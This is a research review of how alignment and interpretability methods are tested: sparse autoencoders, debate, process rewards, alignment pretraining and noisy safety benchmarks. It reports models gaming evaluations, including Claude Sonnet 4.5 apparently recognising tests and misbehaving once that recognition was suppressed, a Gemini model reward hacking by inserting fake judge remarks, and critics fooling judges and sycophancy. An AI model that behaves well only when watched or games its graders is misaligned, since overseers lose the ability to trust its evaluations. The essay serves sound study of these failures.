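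Asking a model doesn't always work. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised the tests. After researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from its activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind's team had once expected autoencoders to excel at this sort of job, but according to its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the best direction came from contrasting a single pair of prompts.

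### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good results with the bad. Autoencoders lost to other methods when researchers began with a concept and tested how well methods could detect or produce it, but they did well in studies where researchers didn't know which concept they were looking for.

In one such study, Movva and others trained an autoencoder on news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions served as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study, Anthropic researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in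 "grab it". Using a tool closely related to the sparse autoencoder, they found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, so it seemed to be planning its rhyme.

Unreliable features do less damage in generating hypotheses than in monitoring, where a feature that misses half of all harmful prompts makes a bad monitor. Researchers can still form a hypothesis from a feature that misses half the relevant headlines, and then check it directly.

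The division between known and unknown concepts is plausible, but Peng, Movva and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, so those results can't be used to test it. There is also at least one possible exception. DeepMind's team cites a study in which autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, a concept people can specify in advance, although they did worse on English-only data. The team still reached much the same view, and calls autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery".

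Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders in that role when auditing its models. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists autoencoder features among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that auditors of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". This is good evidence that people who have to examine a new model find features worth looking at. Without a comparison, it doesn't show that the auditors would have missed anything by using simpler methods.

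*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a competitor to sparse autoencoders that also relies on reconstruction. One language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. People can read the description directly instead of working out what each feature means. During the Opus 4.6 audit, the method helped auditors trace the model's habit of answering English prompts in Russian to faulty training data. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so auditors have to check them by other means. Subhash Kantamneni, who co-led the negative 2025 study of sparse autoencoders, is one of the new method's lead developers.

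### A lower priority or an abandoned idea

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team wrote that it had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders "not because we thought the technique was useless", but because it "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". The evidence supports this judgment well for monitoring prompts, where a linear probe was nearly perfect and didn't require training an autoencoder first. For the field as a whole, the judgment is an informed guess, because the team didn't quantify the investment or the benefits and couldn't know the value of uses that nobody had tried.

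The other meanings of "useless" fit parts of the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues detected no average benefit from autoencoders when data was scarce or unbalanced. Relying on autoencoder features, as implemented, made detection worse on unfamiliar prompts. Nobody showed that autoencoders never help under conditions of interest, and the question-mark feature in DeepMind's data is a small counterexample.

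The team continued to support the method. In December 2025 it released autoencoders for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, though it repeated in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that fundamental research on them remained a low priority. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain the release as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". Unlike Hugging Face's removal of its next-sentence scripts, this release made the method easier to retry and saved other groups the expense of training their own autoencoders.

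Those groups have carried on. Anthropic was still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in June 2026, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), and researchers elsewhere published work on steering and evaluation through the autumn. One team's decision to stop pursuing the method has plainly not led the community to abandon it.

Still, the team's influence is a reason for some caution. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* credits much of the method's popularity to Nanda's enthusiasm and to the many young researchers Nanda mentored. Nanda's disappointment could therefore lead many people to leave at once, including some who were well placed to find uses that DeepMind's tests didn't cover. Nanda has since told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking,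 is probably dead. That is a much larger claim than the probing results could support by themselves, and even if it is true, most of the people still training autoencoders could be doing worthwhile work.

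## Alignment methods and the benchmarks that judge them

Researchers tested sparse autoencoders on more than a hundred tasks before many of them lost interest. Other methods for aligning AI systems have gained or lost support on much less evidence. These include debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge; process rewards, which score every step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer; and alignment pretraining, which adds signals or examples of good behaviour to pretraining. Some disputes about these methods come from noise, which more runs would reduce. Others arise because the tests measured something different from what people wanted to know.

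### Debate with the text visible and hidden

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a system defend different answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, training systems to win debates should train them to tell the truth.

The early tests on people were discouraging. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long passages. The researchers hired writers to argue for a correct and an incorrect answer, then rebut each other. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could read the passage and some extracts the writers had chosen. They chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time without the arguments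 and 72.8% with them. After the rebuttals, the scores were 74.8% and 72.2%. None of these differences was significant, and the researchers concluded that for such questions "debate is not a helpful format".

In their baseline, someone who knew the passage had already picked out the relevant evidence, which is part of what a debate provides. The same group's *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) had found no benefit from one round of arguments, though the extracts helped. The later experiment therefore tested whether arguments add anything once judges have the evidence and the text.

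*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the passage from judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations but could ask questions and prolong the debate. The human debaters included 12 members of a university debate team. The paper compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the passage, but used only AI debaters.

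| Study and debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The first row compares 154 debates with 96 consultancies. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), with a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points. The interval may be too narrow, because many of the 19 participants judged repeatedly. The second row compares 87 debates with 76 consultancies. Its interval runs from about −15 to 10 points, so GPT-4's debates could have been much more or much less useful than its consultancies.

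Khan and colleagues found better evidence that debate between AI models helps human judges. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. They also gave debaters a tool that marked quotations as genuine. With fixed transcripts, judges did better with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.001). GPT-4 debaters had shown no benefit in Michael and colleagues' study, and the difference could be due to Khan and colleagues' better debaters or to chance.

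### Why the results differed

Michael and colleagues listed three differences from the 2022 experiments: longer debates, questions from the judge and a hidden passage. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that the first two aren't necessary. Their debates always lasted three rounds, and judges did equally well whether or not they could intervene.

The remaining explanation is that the passage was hidden from the judge, and another study supports it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with having the judge answer directly. Debate did better when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when nothing was hidden.

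The negative and positive results are therefore compatible. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who can already read the text, and Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps someone who would otherwise depend on a possibly dishonest adviser. More judges would have made both results more precise, but the two studies would still have tested different things.

The positive results are also limited, because consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. It makes an AI adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas an adviser would usually argue for the answer it considers correct. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for more elaborate assistance in two studies of human judges. The researchers knew of no public test in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with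 human judges and a modern frontier model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used this harder baseline with AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and another could agree or object. The judge saw the whole problem. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five debater-judge pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two.

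It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability could explain the pattern. Removing the rebuttals changed nothing, which fits the earlier finding that a second round added little.

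Recent tests with human judges use subjects on which the judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar scientific topics and ensured that about half the judges started with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

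That rise is less impressive than it looks. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct judgements out of 92, and 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. If the judges had tossed coins after the debate, their accuracy would still have risen by nearly nine points on average. The final scores for debate and consultancy are also too close to show a difference with groups of this size. The study is better evidence that debate can move people away from false beliefs than that it makes them reliable judges. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

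### Training with debate

These experiments all used debate to help a judge, but debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI systems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the Gemini model also learned to write critiques, and received a higher reward for a critique when the judge rejected the solution.

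Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, a failure called reward hacking. It inserted fake remarks from the judge, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its true accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near its peak. Training with an exact answer checker reached 77.3%.

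The baseline had three runs with different seeds. The four debate runs differed in their word limits or prompts, and the answer checker had one run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledged that this figure is too high because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. The two-point gain is less certain than the fact that the baseline collapsed and debate didn't.

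Debate nearly failed this test too. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this. If the researchers had stopped after the preliminary runs, they could have reported that debate training makes reward hacking worse. They describe a similar experiment by another group in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

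### Rewarding each step

When a model solves a mathematics problem in many steps, a developer can reward it in two ways:

outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0

process reward = score of step 1 + score of step 2 + … + score of the last step

An outcome reward doesn't show which step caused a wrong answer. A process reward does, but each step has to be judged, and developers usually train another model, called a process reward model, to do this. Hunter Lightman and colleagues made the approach well known in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which step-level labels improved mathematical reasoning.

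In January 2025, DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model listed process reward models under "unsuccessful attempts". DeepSeek gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model encourages reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the added computation in large-scale training.

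DeepSeek published no scores for these attempts, so nobody else can tell how many versions the team tried or how far they fell short. Its account is expert testimony rather than experimental evidence. It deserves some weight because few teams had as much experience with such training, and DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not mean the approach couldn't work. But R1's success, like RoBERTa's before it, gave other developers a reason to copy the recipe whether or not this part of it was right.

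Process rewards could well be harder to hack than learned models that judge final answers and still be easier to hack than an exact answer checker. That would reconcile two later overviews that seem to contradict each other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as easier to hack if developers specify them badly, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them as harder to hack than learned models that judge final answers. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that outcome rewards are hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy, but a process reward model is learned and can be biased.

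Newer methods combine the two kinds of reward. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that corrects for a reward model's tendency to give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions. Suppose the reward model gives two wrong solutions average step scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Subtracting their joint average of 0.8 leaves +0.1 and −0.1, so the higher-scoring one still gets credit, but wrong solutions gain nothing on average. The method improved results on several mathematics benchmarks. Based on its ablations, the paper attributes the gains to this correction and to giving less weight to unstable scores, not to simply adding process rewards.

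*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports consistent improvements over earlier process reward models from tracking whether each step breaks or repairs the argument so far. These results support DeepSeek's complaint about the plain version, but they also give researchers good reason to keep working on the idea. They don't show that DeepSeek should have used process reward models, since none of the papers repeats the test at R1's scale.

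### Alignment from the start of training

Most developers first train a model to imitate text of all kinds and correct its behaviour afterwards. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests objectives meant to guide behaviour from the beginning. The most successful was conditional training, in which a program scores every sentence in the training text and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learns from bad text, but users start its output with the "good" marker.

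"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" reports results for models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the models' text, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with conditional training and 0.0018 for a model that received the same feedback only in the second half of training.

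A single test could have been misleading about some of the alternatives. Unlikelihood training, for example, directly lowers the probability of bad text. Under repeated hostile prompting, it was the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information.

Korbak and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning tests three times and their hostile prompting ten times, but they did not report repeating the pretraining. Even so, a thirteenfold reduction is unlikely to come from the choice of random seed. The measure is a bigger concern, because the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results. The model may have learned to avoid whatever the classifier flags as toxic, including harmless text, while still producing harmful text that the classifier misses.

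Later work used larger models and different data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that training only on safe text made a model more vulnerable to attack after later fine-tuning. Adding unsafe text rewritten with context and warnings lowered the share of successful attacks from 38.8% to 33.6%.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one of two options.

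| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit persisted after later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time.

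Each model had only one pretraining run, because a run took about 20,000 GPU hours. The error bars therefore show variation across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, not across seeds. Noise is still a poor explanation for the drop from 45% to 9%, but a much more plausible one for the rise from 45% to 51%, which disappeared on the textbook questions. The method's apparent loss of 2 to 4 points on general benchmarks may also be noise, since Tice and colleagues say they couldn't measure how much those scores vary naturally.

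For each article-based question, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation. The textbook questions had no such documents, so the model must have learned something more general than individual answers. But the model only chose between two written options, which Tice and colleagues acknowledge measures a tendency, not what a model would do with tools over a long task. They also found that their method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

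Repeated runs may soon be practical. Adding the good examples only in a final stage of one billion tokens worked almost as well after post-training, with a misalignment rate of 15.2% rather than 13.2%. If GPU time is proportional to the number of tokens, that stage takes about 40 GPU hours, so a team could repeat it with many seeds. Those repeats would not measure any variation from the rest of pretraining.

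One experiment also can't settle when to introduce safety data during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that earlier studies added it from the start, and finds that starting midway gave the safest behaviour in ordinary use. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), safety from pretraining lasts better through later fine-tuning, but the models are less useful than those given safety training afterwards, and repeating the process for every model is too expensive. Safety pretraining looks under-tested because of its cost, rather than wrongly dismissed.

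### How noisy safety scores are

A model's safety score can vary with the random seed used in training or with the answers the model happens to write. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested the effect of the training seed by fine-tuning five copies of each model that differed only in their seeds. All the copies were more harmful than the original model, but how much more sometimes varied substantially.

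Variation between a model's answers is easier to measure because measuring it requires no training. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe. Models switched between refusing and complying 7.8% of the time at the setting that makes their output most predictable, and 19.4% of the time at a more random setting. Averaging over many prompts cancels out some of these errors, but they matter if one harmful answer can do damage.

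*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a test of 100 hostile prompts with five seeds and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points. With that much noise, two single-run scores must differ by about 13 points to be significantly different. The gains from the method under test were well above that threshold.

Small tests of reasoning can be noisier still. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on mathematics tests. One of these tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain from a process reward requires about 44 evaluations of each model. That many evaluations is feasible, but the training still needs to be repeated as well.

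### What more runs cannot fix

Suppose a benchmark score differs from the quantity of interest by a fixed bias *b*, and each run adds random noise with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of an average over *n* runs is

error² = *b*² + σ²/*n*

More runs shrink only the second term. If σ is 4.8 points and *b* is 10, going from one run to 25 lowers the typical error from about 11 points to 10, but makes the wrong score look very reliable.

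AI graders can add both random error and bias. In the 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight verdicts on every solution, which averaged out some of its inconsistency, but each verdict could still be swayed by remarks that impersonated the judge. Khan and colleagues dealt with a similar bias more directly by judging each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped.

A benchmark can also reward general ability while claiming to measure safety. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues studied this in a paper called *Safetywashing*. They used ordinary benchmarks to give many models a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, so a developer could appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. To credit a safety method, researchers need to look at what is left after accounting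 for capability:

safety score = constant + *k* × capability score + remainder

If *k* is 0.5 and a new method scores 10 points higher on capability and 6 points higher on safety, the capability gain accounts for 5 of the 6 safety points.

A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with capability. More capable models may be more truthful because they know more, and users benefit from that truthfulness whatever its cause. We also can't infer much from the correlation about a controlled experiment in which only the safety method changes. Tice and colleagues' models had the same size and nearly the same data, and the safer ones scored slightly worse on general benchmarks, so greater capability can't explain why they were safer.

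Models that recognise tests cause a different problem. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour only after researchers had suppressed its apparent recognition of being tested. Running the original tests a thousand more times would have measured more precisely how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

Even without such recognition, good behaviour may be limited to situations like those in the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure computer code, which made them misbehave widely, and then on harmless examples meant to repair the damage. The models did better on the standard evaluation with more harmless examples, but even with the largest number of them, the misalignment persisted when a prompt set up a coding task. A developer who ran only the standard evaluation would have believed that the repair had worked and kept it.

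Whether a training method seems useful can also depend on which fault researchers measure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods of training a model to answer related questions consistently, using 108 models with deliberately induced faults. The training generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers who measured only one of these faults would have reached a clear but misleading conclusion.

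### The costs of two mistakes

Noise is a serious problem for only a few of the results here, such as GPT-4's debates in 2023 and the small effect of documents about badly behaved AI. Unsuitable tests misled people more. Tests in which judges could read the passage made debate look useless, and other tests made the repair of misaligned models look complete. Readers can't check DeepSeek's rejection of process rewards for either problem, because the company published no test.

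Wrongly dropping an alignment method loses whatever protection it would have given. Wrongly keeping one wastes money and, more seriously, may persuade a developer to release a dangerous model or relax other safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that a method works, *B* the benefit of relying on it if it does, and *H* the harm of relying on it if it doesn't. Relying on it makes sense only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

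If misplaced trust in a method would do nine times as much harm as a working method does good, the developer should be at least 90% sure the method works before relying on it. Continuing to study it requires much less confidence. A method with a 30% chance of working could deserve more research, but nobody should depend on it yet.

Keeping an ineffective alignment method does much less harm if developers add it to their existing safeguards without relaxing any of them. This may be hard, because developers are tempted to move faster when a method scores well on a benchmark. Dropping an effective method does more harm if developers need it by a certain date, since researchers may revive it too late to prevent a serious accident.

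Later teams can identify a useless training objective with an ablation, but an ineffective safety method is harder to detect. If the benchmark overstates the method's effect, removing the method lowers the score, so the ablation appears to confirm that it works. The failure may show only in rare situations that the benchmark leaves out, and a company has little incentive to look for them after announcing that its model is safe.
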